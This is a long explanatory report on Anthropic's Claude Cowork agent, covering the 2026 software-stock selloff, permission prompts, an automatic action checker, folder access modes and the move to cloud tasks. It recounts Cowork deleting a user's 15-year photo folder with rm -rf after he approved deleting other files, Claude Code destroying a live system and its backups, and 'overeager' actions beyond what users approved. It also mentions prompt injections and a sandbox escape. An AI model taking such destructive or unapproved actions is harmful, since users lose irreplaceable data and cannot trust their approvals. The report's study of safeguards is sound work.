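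Oliver Hart, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Harvard, was less sure. AI makes it cheaper for a vendor to adapt its product to each customer, which favours buying. But some vendors charge customers to move their data elsewhere, which gives customers a reason to build. Hart added that some customers might start building only to get a better price from the vendor, which would then keep the customer but lose revenue.

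Kahn compares this with desktop publishing. It made opening a print shop easier, so the number of American shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, although people had expected the technology to destroy commercial printing. Competition then cut profits, and many shops merged or closed. Selling printing shares may therefore have been the right decision, even for an investor who wrongly feared that customers would print everything themselves.

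### Data, liability and the cost of switching

The replies to both arguments rest on what customers get from a software company besides the program, such as data that nobody else has. Anthropic's legal plugin, for example, had no equivalent of the case collection that lawyers pay Thomson Reuters to search. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* cites Nicolas Bustamante, the chief executive of Fintool, who also counted regulatory compliance and network effects (a product becoming more valuable as more people use it) among the advantages that AI could not easily remove.

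Liability is another reason to buy from established vendors. A company that buys its payroll program, rather than writing its own, has a supplier to call and a contract to rely on if the program calculates tax wrongly. Anthropic likewise left responsibility with the customer when it advised having attorneys check the legal plugin's output.

Changing systems also takes time. Nolan reports that Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, said large organisations cannot replace established ways of working overnight. James Cortada, a historian of information technology at the University of Minnesota, told Kahn that companies had taken four decades to move from COBOL, an old programming language, to newer ones. He thought customers would mostly use the AI features that their existing vendors added.

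*The Headless Firm* argues that switching will not stay expensive, because agents cost so little to set up that a company can change providers instantly. That may be true of the agent, but it is much less true of the database the agent works on, which may hold 20 years of customer records and feed a dozen other programs.

These replies give stronger reasons for companies to keep their software than to keep paying for as many seats. A company can leave all its data with Salesforce because moving it would be far too expensive, and still renew for 700 people instead of 1,000.

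### Who called the fall illogical

At a Cisco conference that week, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software "the most illogical thing in the world". He later told CNBC that the markets were wrong, because agents would use existing software. His reply addresses the fear that companies will stop needing software, but it doesn't address the argument about seats unless vendors find a way to charge for the agents. Huang also had a commercial interest in good news about AI, since Nvidia sells the chips it runs on.

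Vivek Arya, a senior analyst at Bank of America, called the selling "indiscriminate" and "logically inconsistent". According to *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026), the supposed inconsistency was that investors were marking down the largest technology companies because their spending on AI was earning too little, and software companies because AI was so successful that it would replace them. Dubach writes that these reasons cannot both be true.

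If several AI companies compete hard on price, they may earn poor returns on their spending even as their cheap products take business from software vendors. Most of the benefit would then go to the customers of both.

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, called predictions of the death of SaaS "premature". It thought Cowork might disrupt individual tasks but was no replacement for the programs that run critical operations. Mike Cannon-Brookes, who runs the software company Atlassian, told shareholders he was convinced that AI was great for the company, although "others think software is dead". Atlassian shares had fallen around 70% in a year.

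By contrast, Ingrid Curtis, chief executive of the engineering company Sparq, said in WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork's Debut* (2026) that "this isn't fear, it's repricing". Software companies had counted on customers who found it too hard to leave and accepted a price rise every year, and she thought AI gave those customers an alternative. She did not expect the vendors to disappear. Her own company sells AI engineering, so she too had something to gain. Su expected lasting losses for products that were easy to copy, but thought platforms deeply connected to other systems might benefit.

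Some investors bet that the pessimists were right. Longport's *AI fear leads to a sharp decline in software stocks* reports that hedge funds had shorted about $24 billion of software shares. Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less.

A small cut in expected growth can cause a large fall in a share's price, even if no investor believes that software is finished. In a simple standard formula, a share is worth next year's cash payment divided by r − g, where r is the annual return investors require and g is the annual rate at which they expect payments to grow forever. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the share is worth 25 times the payment. If g drops to 4%, it is worth 20 times the payment, or 20% less. An investor who expected agents to reduce a vendor's long-term growth rate by one percentage point could therefore accept most of the replies above and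 still sell.

### Timing and the pattern of losses

The best evidence that the plugins caused the selling on Tuesday 3 February is that the legal plugin attracted the most attention and legal companies had some of the day's worst losses. Thomson Reuters fell about 11 percentage points more than the iShares software fund. A general loss of confidence in software would not explain that difference.

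The best-known rival explanations also involve events on other days. Microsoft and SAP had disappointed investors the previous Thursday. Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents, all came out two days after Tuesday's fall, so they cannot have caused it.

Anthropic released the legal plugin on Friday 30 January, though Kahn dates it to Monday 2 February, which would make the reaction almost immediate. Investors therefore had all of Monday to sell Thomson Reuters and mostly did not, which slightly weakens the case that the plugin caused the fall. They may have taken a working day to notice the four paragraphs about the tool. Once the selling began in London on Tuesday, other investors may also have sold because prices were falling and learned about the plugin afterwards.

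The case that Cowork caused the sector's longer decline is much weaker. WTOP reported that Salesforce had fallen about 45% and Adobe more than 38% over the 12 months to early February, and Cowork had existed for less than four weeks of that period. Constellation Research found that after Tuesday's fall, Adobe was 44% below its price of five years earlier and Workday was 37% below.

Lenders had become worried earlier still. Credit Benchmark, which combines the internal risk ratings of more than 40 financial institutions, told WTOP that its measure of credit risk at software companies around the world had worsened by 13.9% between December 2021 and December 2025. Serious deterioration began in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. AI may well have caused much of this, but Cowork could not have, because it had not yet been released.

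Interest rates also made the shares more sensitive. Sutanto Widjaja, chief investment officer at Farther Institutional, said that with ten-year US government bonds yielding between 4% and 4.5%, investors punished companies whose profits lay far in the future for any hint of slower growth.

This evidence suggests that the plugins set off the fall of 3 February because investors already had a theory about agents and software and were waiting for examples. The same announcement two years earlier would probably have drawn little notice.

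### Event studies

Economists usually test such claims with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with some benchmark, then see how far it departed from that pattern around the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly the share responds to the benchmark. On 3 February, the software fund fell 4.6% and the S&P 500 fell 0.84%. If software shares normally move one and a half times as much as the market, the fund should have fallen about 1.3%, which leaves 3.3 percentage points unexplained. This rough calculation does not show how much of the remainder came from the plugins.

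The closest academic study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), examined 31 companies around Anthropic news on three other dates, 27 January, 24 February and 5 March. The February news was about Claude's ability to modernise old COBOL programs. Over the three trading days around it, eight IT service companies that help maintain such programs, including IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.4%. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use old systems averaged −2.6%, although cheaper modernisation should have helped them.

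Gong calls these results exploratory, and the benchmark makes them hard to apply to Cowork. It consists of seven technology companies, including Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe and Intuit. Investors had been selling these companies because of AI, so a fall across the whole software sector would barely show up in the results. Software shares also rose on 24 and 25 February, which may explain part of the service companies' −6.4%.

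Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their shares had moved with growth in AI use. They measured that growth using records of 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. In the five days around releases from leading AI developers, shares in the highest-ranked companies outperformed those in the lowest-ranked by 1.7%. After they adjusted for other known influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly statistically significant.

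This supports the idea that AI releases help some companies' shares relative to others, though the study does not examine Cowork or its plugins separately. It found that much of the effect builds up between releases. The highest-ranked companies did better by about 0.6% a week across the whole sample, and by 0.34% when weeks with major releases were left out. Such a slow adjustment fits the long decline of software shares better than an explanation based on one product.

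### From late February to the April low

Investors sold more shares after Anthropic's next releases. On 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in software and suggests fixes, and shares in security companies fell. Khan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's Huang believes markets are wrong on software selloff* that IBM and several security companies had their steepest declines in years around this time.

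The S&P software and services index fell 25% between Cowork's launch on 12 January and 23 February, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. The next day Anthropic announced plugins that connected Cowork to products from other companies, including Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and FactSet. Claude would now work through the programs that investors had expected it to replace. Software shares jumped and rose again on the 25th, but recovered only part of their losses.

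This rebound is further evidence that investors were reacting to Anthropic in particular. It also suggests that they had not thought carefully about seats. If a salesperson can update Salesforce by asking Claude, the first step in the argument about seats has already happened, and the partnership makes that step easier.

When Kahn's article appeared in late March, software shares were about 8% below their level at the end of January. They then fell again, and the S&P 500 software and services index reached its lowest point in April, more than 26% below its late-January level, according to a Reuters article by Jose (2026), *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. This may not be the index that had lost 25% by February, because S&P publishes more than one software index.

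### The recovery

The iShares software fund gained 41% between April and 13 October, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). That is slightly more than the 35% rise a share needs to recover from a 26% loss.

The recovery was uneven. On 26 August, Intuit fell 12% on fears that AI would hurt both its tax software and its accounting program, QuickBooks, according to a headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*. In early September, the IGV fund was still down for the year, and investors withdrew $700 million from it in one session, hours before the data company Snowflake reported strong results, according to *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software* (Ehsan, 2026).

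On 6 October the S&P 500 software and services index reached its highest level since November 2025, up 5% for the year. It had risen more between July and September than in any quarter since 2020. Jose attributes the rise to good results from companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, and to partnerships with AI developers. Shares in three of the largest security companies, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, had more than doubled in price during 2026. Investors had sold security shares in February because AI could find software weaknesses, but by October they were buying the shares because customers were spending more to protect themselves from AI.

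Software shares still did far worse over the year than chipmakers, whose index was up 87.5%. The software index also leaves out Thomson Reuters, RELX, Wolters Kluwer and LegalZoom, so its recovery doesn't show whether the legal companies, where the link to Cowork was clearest, recovered too.

### Revenue since February

Company results have been much better than the sellers feared. Analysts raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by October. Rebecca Wettemann, head of the research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse had not happened "anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Profit is an imperfect test of the argument about seats, though, because a company can increase profit by cutting costs while revenue slows.

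Salesforce is a more direct test because it sells seats, which customers buy for their employees, and was among the companies investors worried about most. On 2 December it reported record revenue of $11.63 billion for the three months to the end of October, 13% more than a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Marc Benioff, its chief executive, described the seats as "durable".

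Part of that growth came from buying other companies. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) notes that Informatica, a data company Salesforce had acquired, contributed $470 million. Without it, revenue would still have grown by 8% to 9%, in contrast to the 30% loss in the invented example.

Salesforce forecast revenue growth of 8% to 10% for the following quarter, less than analysts had hoped, and its shares fell more than 10% after the market closed. It also forecast 9% growth in revenue that customers had committed to but it had not yet booked, while analysts had expected 11%. This figure matters more than past revenue to the argument about seats because it is an earlier sign of what customers have agreed to buy, though it still points to slower growth rather than a decline.

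Customers who want fewer seats generally have to wait until their contracts end. Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with every type of customer, which protects its revenue but means any loss of seats would take longer to appear. A good year therefore doesn't show whether investors who sold their shares were wrong or just early. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a greater threat.

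Alongside its results, Salesforce announced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets salespeople update their records by talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. It had already made similar connections to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Desiree Motamedi, the company's chief product marketing officer, said that a customer's existing permissions and controls would still apply. Salesforce loses nothing if everyone who uses it through a chatbot still needs a paid seat. But those users will rarely see Salesforce itself, and their employers may ask for a lower price when the contract ends.

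## Deleted files and the limits of asking permission

An agent can also destroy files without being attacked. At launch, Anthropic promised that Cowork would ask before taking significant actions, but also warned that Claude might misinterpret instructions about deleting files and advised users to give "very clear guidance". Within a month, a user reported that Cowork had asked to delete some files and, after he agreed, had deleted a different folder.

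### What write access permits

A program with write access to a folder can create, edit, overwrite, rename, move and delete files there. Cowork needs most of these abilities even to sort a downloads folder, and several can cause data loss. If Claude saves a new budget under the old one's name, the old figures disappear, but the folder looks the same. Renaming a file can do similar damage if another file already has the new name.

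Deletion is easier to notice, but it can be harder to reverse than people expect. A file dragged to the Trash on a Mac stays there until the user empties it, but an agent usually deletes files with a command such as `rm`, which bypasses the Trash.

The virtual machine could stop a bad command from wiping the rest of the disk, but it did not protect the connected folder, where Claude's changes were meant to take effect. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2026 that a compromised Claude "could still damage what's inside the workspace folder". The folder was still exposed after Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine. Claude's file tools then worked on it directly from the user's computer, according to the company.

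How much a user could lose to a mistake depended largely on which folder they connected. Connecting the desktop put everything on it at risk, while connecting a new folder with copies of six invoices limited the possible loss to those copies.

### Nick Davidov's account

Nick Davidov, a co-founder of the venture capital firm DVC, described such a loss on X in February 2026. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database dates the loss to 7 February and presents it as an allegation. The press reports rely on Davidov's posts, so this is his account.

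Davidov asked Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, Cowork asked permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. Cowork then tried to rename a folder and deleted it by mistake. The folder held the photographs his wife had taken over 15 years, including pictures of their children and of friends' weddings. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were more than 15,000 photographs.

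In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes a screenshot of Claude's explanation. Claude wrote that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder", which was really the existing "photos" folder. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Macs and Linux also have `rmdir`, which deletes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise reports an error. If Claude's explanation is right, `rmdir` would not have deleted the photographs.

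The mistake may have come from a difference between Linux and macOS. Linux normally treats "Photos" and "photos" as separate folders, while a Mac by default treats them as the same one. An agent used to Linux could try to rename "Photos" to "photos", think it now had two folders, and delete the one it thought was left over. This is only a guess, because the reports do not give the name of the supposedly empty folder.

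Davidov found nothing in the Trash, and recovery software found nothing on the disk. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, had already copied the deletion. dev.ua reports that his wife had not set up Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, while NDTV reports that Time Machine failed. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and it restored tens of thousands of files.

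Davidov advised others not to let Cowork into their "actual file system" or near anything "hard to repair". Anthropic's own advice was inconsistent. Anthropic warned on its help page, in a copy from about early February, that Claude could permanently delete files, and suggested a dedicated working folder. But Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* tells users to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". Davidov had given Cowork a similar task.

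### What could have saved the photographs

Limiting Cowork to a folder that didn't contain the photographs would have prevented the loss. Cowork needed access to the desktop to tidy it, but Davidov could have quickly moved the photographs elsewhere first if he knew they were there. He may not have known, since it was his wife's computer.

The approval prompt did not help, because Davidov had agreed to delete other files. Another prompt naming the photos folder might have stopped Cowork if he had read it. Anthropic now promises in *Use Claude Cowork safely* that Cowork will ask before it permanently deletes any files and will proceed only if the user selects "Allow".

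How much asking permission protects the user depends on what the permission covers. If it covers only the files listed in the permission prompt, the user can check them before approving. If it covers every deletion for the rest of the task, a user who lets Claude remove some temporary files has also approved any later deletions, including mistaken ones. In a settings reference for companies that run the desktop app with other model providers, Anthropic says that scheduled tasks can reuse an approval for "folder deletes" for 30 days. This suggests that some approvals cover more than one list of files.

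A setting that blocked deletion would have made `rm -rf` fail, whatever Claude believed about the folder. It would also have stopped Cowork from removing the temporary Office files, so Davidov might well have switched it off for this job.

A backup would have made recovery much easier, though it would not have prevented the mistake. iCloud's normal syncing did not serve as a backup because it copied the deletion like any other change. The photographs survived in Apple's separate store of removed files, which keeps them for a limited time. If the family had noticed the loss two months later, they might have had no copy left.

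A backup also has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Claude Code deleted a live system and its backups while Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was using it to move a website to a new server. Claude had run destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers. A Cowork user who keeps the only backup in the connected folder takes a similar risk.

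### How often people refuse

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users had approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of what an agent asks to do is harmless and a careful user would approve it too, so these percentages do not show that people were careless. But Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have found plans easier to judge than commands, and they saw far fewer plans. They could also reject a plan because they wanted the work done differently, so the gap is only a rough sign of how closely they were reading.

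Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested attention more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring, and approving the prompt did no harm. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

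Anthropic's automatic checker, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the checker Claude Code's default on most plans. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and someone with family photographs in the folder might read the commands more carefully. But this does not easily explain why the testers caught fewer commands as the session went on, since they had nothing to lose at the beginning either.

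Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. It had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

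### What the automatic checker misses

In May, Anthropic said the checker caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a software project). Claude tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user might have meant only those on their own computer.

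The 83% comes from just 52 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, and the checker missed about nine of them. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions, so it rarely interrupted ordinary work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. Sometimes the user had approved something similar earlier. This closely resembles Davidov's account, in which he approved one deletion and Claude carried out another.

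If Claude's explanation to Davidov was right, though, deleting the photographs was what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, because Claude misjudged what the command would affect. The 83% does not measure such mistakes. The checker would also have had trouble spotting this one, because it receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not the results of those commands, partly so that hidden instructions in a file cannot influence it. It could not have learned from a list of the folder's contents that the folder was full. It might still have blocked the command, because Davidov had never asked Claude to delete that folder.

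All these figures come from Claude Code, and there seem to be none for Cowork. They are still relevant because Cowork also relies on approval prompts and now offers automatic checking, and many of its users know less about commands than programmers do. If programmers stop reading prompts they could understand, office workers who can't understand them are unlikely to review them more carefully.

Programmers can also recover more easily from a bad edit, because they usually keep their work under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. Claude Code's automatic mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check because the programmer can review the changes in version control afterwards. A folder of contracts on an office computer often has no such history.

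Answering a request to delete 12 named files takes no technical knowledge, so Cowork's users might do better than the testers if Cowork asked in those terms and didn't ask too often.

Willison wrote in March 2026 that he trusted fixed limits on file and network access "a whole lot more" than AI-based checks. The most useful limit for preventing accidental damage is on what Claude can do in each folder.

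### Three kinds of folder access

Anthropic's May article lists three kinds of access in Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion.

| Access | What Claude can do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Open files and use their contents | Confidential information, which Claude can still read |
| Read-write without deletion | Also create and change files | Existing contents, which Claude can still overwrite or edit wrongly |
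| Read-write | Also delete files | Everything in the folder |

Read-only access would have been too strict for Davidov's job, since Cowork has to change a folder to tidy it. Read-only access suits work such as summarising contracts, where Claude can save the summary in a different folder.

Individual users have less choice than the table suggests. In its safety guide, Anthropic advises them to choose their folders carefully and describes the deletion prompt, but doesn't mention a setting that makes a folder read-only or blocks deletion altogether. Cowork may connect a folder without permission to delete, then add that permission to the folder when the user selects "Allow". If it already worked this way in February, Davidov's approval to delete the temporary files could also have allowed Cowork to delete the photographs. Anthropic has not described the mechanism in enough detail to confirm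 this.

Organisations have more control. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*, administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can limit which folders employees connect, and Enterprise owners can also mark a folder "Read only". Companies that use other model providers can set each folder to read-only or read-write. Neither set of instructions includes a no-delete option for administrators.

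Read-only access also has gaps. It stops Claude's file tools from changing a folder, but shell commands can still change it in the desktop app's Code tab, which runs Claude Code. Anthropic therefore recommends using operating system permissions for folders that must not change. It also advises companies with other model providers not to list an employee's entire home folder, even as read-only, because Claude could read the login keys stored there.

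Folder settings also do not apply when Claude uses the computer by clicking and typing on the screen. It can use an app the user has approved to change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the deletion prompt does not cover this. For example, someone who has connected only one folder can lose that protection by letting Claude operate the Mac's file browser.

### Precautions

The most useful precaution is a backup that keeps older versions of files where Claude cannot reach them. It protects against overwriting as well as deletion, and it works even if every prompt and checker fails. A Time Machine drive would do, as long as the user disconnects it before giving Cowork a risky job. Restoring a file or two as a test also helps, since in NDTV's version of Davidov's story, a backup failed when he needed it.

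Putting copies in a separate folder limits what an attacker could steal and protects the originals from accidents. It works much like read-only access but needs no special setting, as long as the user checks the results before moving them back. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* also advises connecting only the folders a task needs. Davidov's advice to keep Cowork out of the real file system is sensible if it means working on copies, but copying an entire photo collection may take more space than the computer has.

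For a large job, the user can ask for a plan before Claude changes anything. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than individual requests, which suggests they gave plans more thought. The user can also tell Claude to move unwanted files into a folder called "To delete" and then empty it themselves. Claude might misread this instruction, so the folder does not replace a backup.

Anthropic acknowledges that users cannot check every command, and suggests they watch for signs that Claude is opening files they did not mention or going beyond the task. It also says users remain responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf. If files go missing, the user should stop the task at once and look in the cloud service's folder of deleted files. iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for only 30 days.

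## From a folder on the user's computer to Anthropic's servers

At launch, Cowork's agent worked in a virtual machine on the user's Mac, and only the language model ran on Anthropic's servers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let Claude do more on the user's machine, then in July it began moving work off it. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers, and people on those plans can no longer choose to keep a task on their own computer.

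### More access to the computer

On 10 February, Anthropic released Cowork for Windows with all the features of the Mac version. The same update added standing instructions. Global instructions, such as a preferred tone, apply to every session, while folder instructions apply only when the user is working in a particular folder. Claude can also edit the folder instructions itself, which saves some typing but means that a prompt injection could persist there between sessions, as it could in Cowork's memory.

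On 25 February, Anthropic added scheduled tasks, which let a user have Cowork repeat a job such as a weekly report, as long as the computer was awake at the time.

On 17 March, Anthropic began letting Pro and Max subscribers send tasks to Cowork from a phone, through a feature called Dispatch. A message went from the phone to Anthropic's servers and then to a component of the desktop app, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*. The work still ran on the computer, so Dispatch stopped working when the computer went to sleep, as TestingCatalog's *Anthropic prepares Cowork support for mobile apps* (2026) points out.

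Six days later, Anthropic released a preview of computer use, which lets Claude point, click and type on the user's real desktop. Claude first looks for a connector to the service it needs, such as Slack, and operates the screen only if there isn't one, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*. With Dispatch, someone on a train could have Claude operate their Mac at home.

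Computer use bypassed the virtual machine, because Claude's clicks took effect on the Mac itself. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* warns that Claude operates the screen "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

The research preview ended on 9 April, when Anthropic made Cowork generally available on macOS and Windows. Reporters had described Microsoft as Cowork's main rival in January, but by then the company was testing a version of the technology in its own Copilot assistant, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows*.

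### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

By May, Anthropic had also moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine to run directly on the user's computer. The code Claude wrote stayed inside the virtual machine.

The main reason for the move was reliability, since Cowork had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. After the move, Claude could still talk to the user, read and edit files in connected folders and fetch web pages while the virtual machine was down. Only commands and scripts failed, with the message "workspace unavailable". A user could still have a contract summarised, and might not notice the fault, but would have to wait for a repair to get an Excel file, because Claude builds those with a script.

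Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. Anthropic found them hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some also needed to reach a database or another program on the computer itself, which they couldn't do from inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now treats a local connector like any other software a user decides to install.

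Anthropic said the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limited which files and network addresses Claude's code could reach. This argument is convincing for code but less so for Claude's file tools. In January, the virtual machine kept those tools away from the rest of the disk. After the move, they ran on the computer itself, and a permission system in the Claude app controlled which folders they could open. This protection depends on Anthropic having written the permission system correctly, and in the same article the company says the layer you build yourself is the weakest.

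Organisations that joined during the research preview got the new design later. In June, Anthropic was still telling them that they were on the old design and that it would email their administrators before switching them.

### July to October: into the cloud

On 7 July, Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and phones, starting with Max subscribers. Sessions now ran on Anthropic's servers by default, though users could still run them locally, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*.

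The user could now close the laptop and Claude would keep working. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of a task scheduled for 6 am on Monday. Claude reads the email threads and call transcripts for a client meeting, writes a briefing and drafts a follow-up email. If it needs a decision, it sends the question to the user's phone. People whose employers would not let them install the desktop app could also use Cowork.

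In August, Anthropic turned the side panel of its Chrome extension into a Cowork session that the user could continue on another device, according to *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Anthropic also let Cowork tasks in the cloud share memory with ordinary chats.

On 26 August, Anthropic added a browser inside the desktop app. Unlike the Chrome extension, it starts without the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. The user can sign in to sites there or import logins from another browser. The import list has every site already selected, so a user who clicks through it quickly gives Claude all of those logins. Banks and email are at the top and labeled as sensitive, but the user has to deselect them.

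On 16 September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with chat on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises that users "keep the final say". Users no longer pick a mode, because Claude decides whether a request needs a quick answer or a longer task. In January, opening the Cowork tab made it clear that the user was about to start an agent. Now a conversation that began with a question can turn into work on the user's files, though only those the user has made available.

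On 6 October, Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" setting for Pro, Max and a newer individual plan, Ultra. Users who had chosen that setting saw a notice the next time they opened the app. Tasks they had already started on the computer stayed there, and users could finish them. Scheduled tasks moved to the cloud automatically.

The table compares the three designs. The language model ran on Anthropic's servers in all of them.

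| | January 2026 | After the agent loop moved | Cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | Directly on the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Claude's code | In the same virtual machine | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Files in connected folders | Claude opens them in place | Claude opens them in place | Claude fetches copies as it needs them |
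| When the laptop closes | Work stops | Work stops | Work continues without local files |

Anthropic has kept adding to Claude since then. On 21 October it opened a preview of Claude Duet, a separate app in which Claude acts as a "proactive agent". In November it began letting American subscribers link their bank and credit card accounts to Claude, although it still warns Cowork users against sharing financial documents. MacRumors (2026) reports that a Claude app for the Apple Watch followed on 1 December.

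### How a cloud task reaches a local file

Suppose a bookkeeper has connected a folder of invoices and asks for the total for March. On a Pro plan, the task would now run roughly like this:

1. Anthropic creates a sandbox on its servers for this session alone, and the agent loop starts there.
2. Claude asks to see what is in the folder. The request travels to the desktop app on the bookkeeper's computer.
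3. The app checks that the bookkeeper has connected the folder and allowed this kind of access.
4. Claude picks out the March invoices, and the app sends copies of those files to the sandbox. The rest stay on the computer.
5. Claude adds up the invoices on Anthropic's servers and saves the result in the session. If the bookkeeper wants a spreadsheet in the folder, Claude writes it there through the app.

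If the bookkeeper closes the laptop after the fourth step, Claude can finish the sum but can't save the spreadsheet to the folder. The bookkeeper can follow the task from a phone, but Claude can reach the folder only if the session began on the desktop or is a scheduled task, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*.

The cloud sandbox has some security advantages. It can't connect to addresses on the user's home or office network, and the logins for connectors never enter it. All its traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code run by Claude can't alter the proxy, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. By contrast, the traffic check that Anthropic added after PromptArmor's attack in January was inside the virtual machine.

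With a cloud sandbox, an escape like the one researchers disclosed in July would let code reach Anthropic's servers instead of the user's Mac. That is better for the Mac's owner, but servers that handle many customers' files are a more attractive target than one person's laptop.

Like the local virtual machine, though, the cloud sandbox can't stop a prompt injection from misusing access that the user has granted.

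### Rieseberg's case for the local computer

In March, Felix Rieseberg had argued for keeping Claude on the user's machine. When a host of Latent Space asked him whether everything should simply run in the cloud, he replied that Silicon Valley undervalued the local computer. He asked why, if it mattered so little, everyone in the industry used a MacBook and not an iPad or a Chromebook.

He thought Claude needed the same tools as the person it worked for. He did not have the patience to move them to the cloud one at a time, because he would have to give another service permission for each and keep those permissions up to date. He also doubted that everyone would want a copy of their entire computer on somebody else's server.

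His most practical objection was about logins. With permission, Anthropic could copy the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites and use them from a server. But many sites lock an account when the same login is used in two places, and a user locked out of a bank account might have to visit a branch with a passport.

Rieseberg was unsure whether Claude should have its own computer, take over the user's when the user stepped away, or work on one in the cloud. Still, he expected to "double down on your computer".

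By October, Rieseberg was explaining the opposite decision, to run everything in the cloud, in an X post reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). He wrote that users had disliked the virtual machine's use of disk space and battery power, its effect on performance, and having work stop when they closed the laptop. Moving to the cloud, he wrote, solved these problems and let people use Cowork from a phone.

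The new design addresses some of his objections from March. The built-in browser still runs on the user's computer, so websites detect the usual device and should be less likely to lock the account. Claude also fetches individual files instead of copying the whole disk. But both features work only while the desktop app is open, so someone who asks Cowork to sort a downloads folder, the first example in the launch post, still has to leave the laptop open. People whose material is already online, in email or a shared document store, benefit most.

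Rieseberg's reasons also explain adding a cloud version better than they explain removing the local one. Anyone who disliked the battery drain had been able to use the cloud since July. The removal also didn't spare Anthropic the work of maintaining two designs, because it still offers local sessions to companies. The merger with chat may be a better explanation, and it fits the timing, though this is a guess. A conversation that starts on a phone has no computer to run on, and a local option would have brought back the choice of modes that Anthropic had just removed.

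### The cost in privacy

Anything Claude read in a file always went to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, so Cowork was never fully private. But a local script could sometimes keep most of a file on the computer. If Claude wrote a program to add up the salaries in a payroll spreadsheet, the program could read every row in the virtual machine and send the model only the total. In a cloud task, the whole spreadsheet goes to Anthropic.

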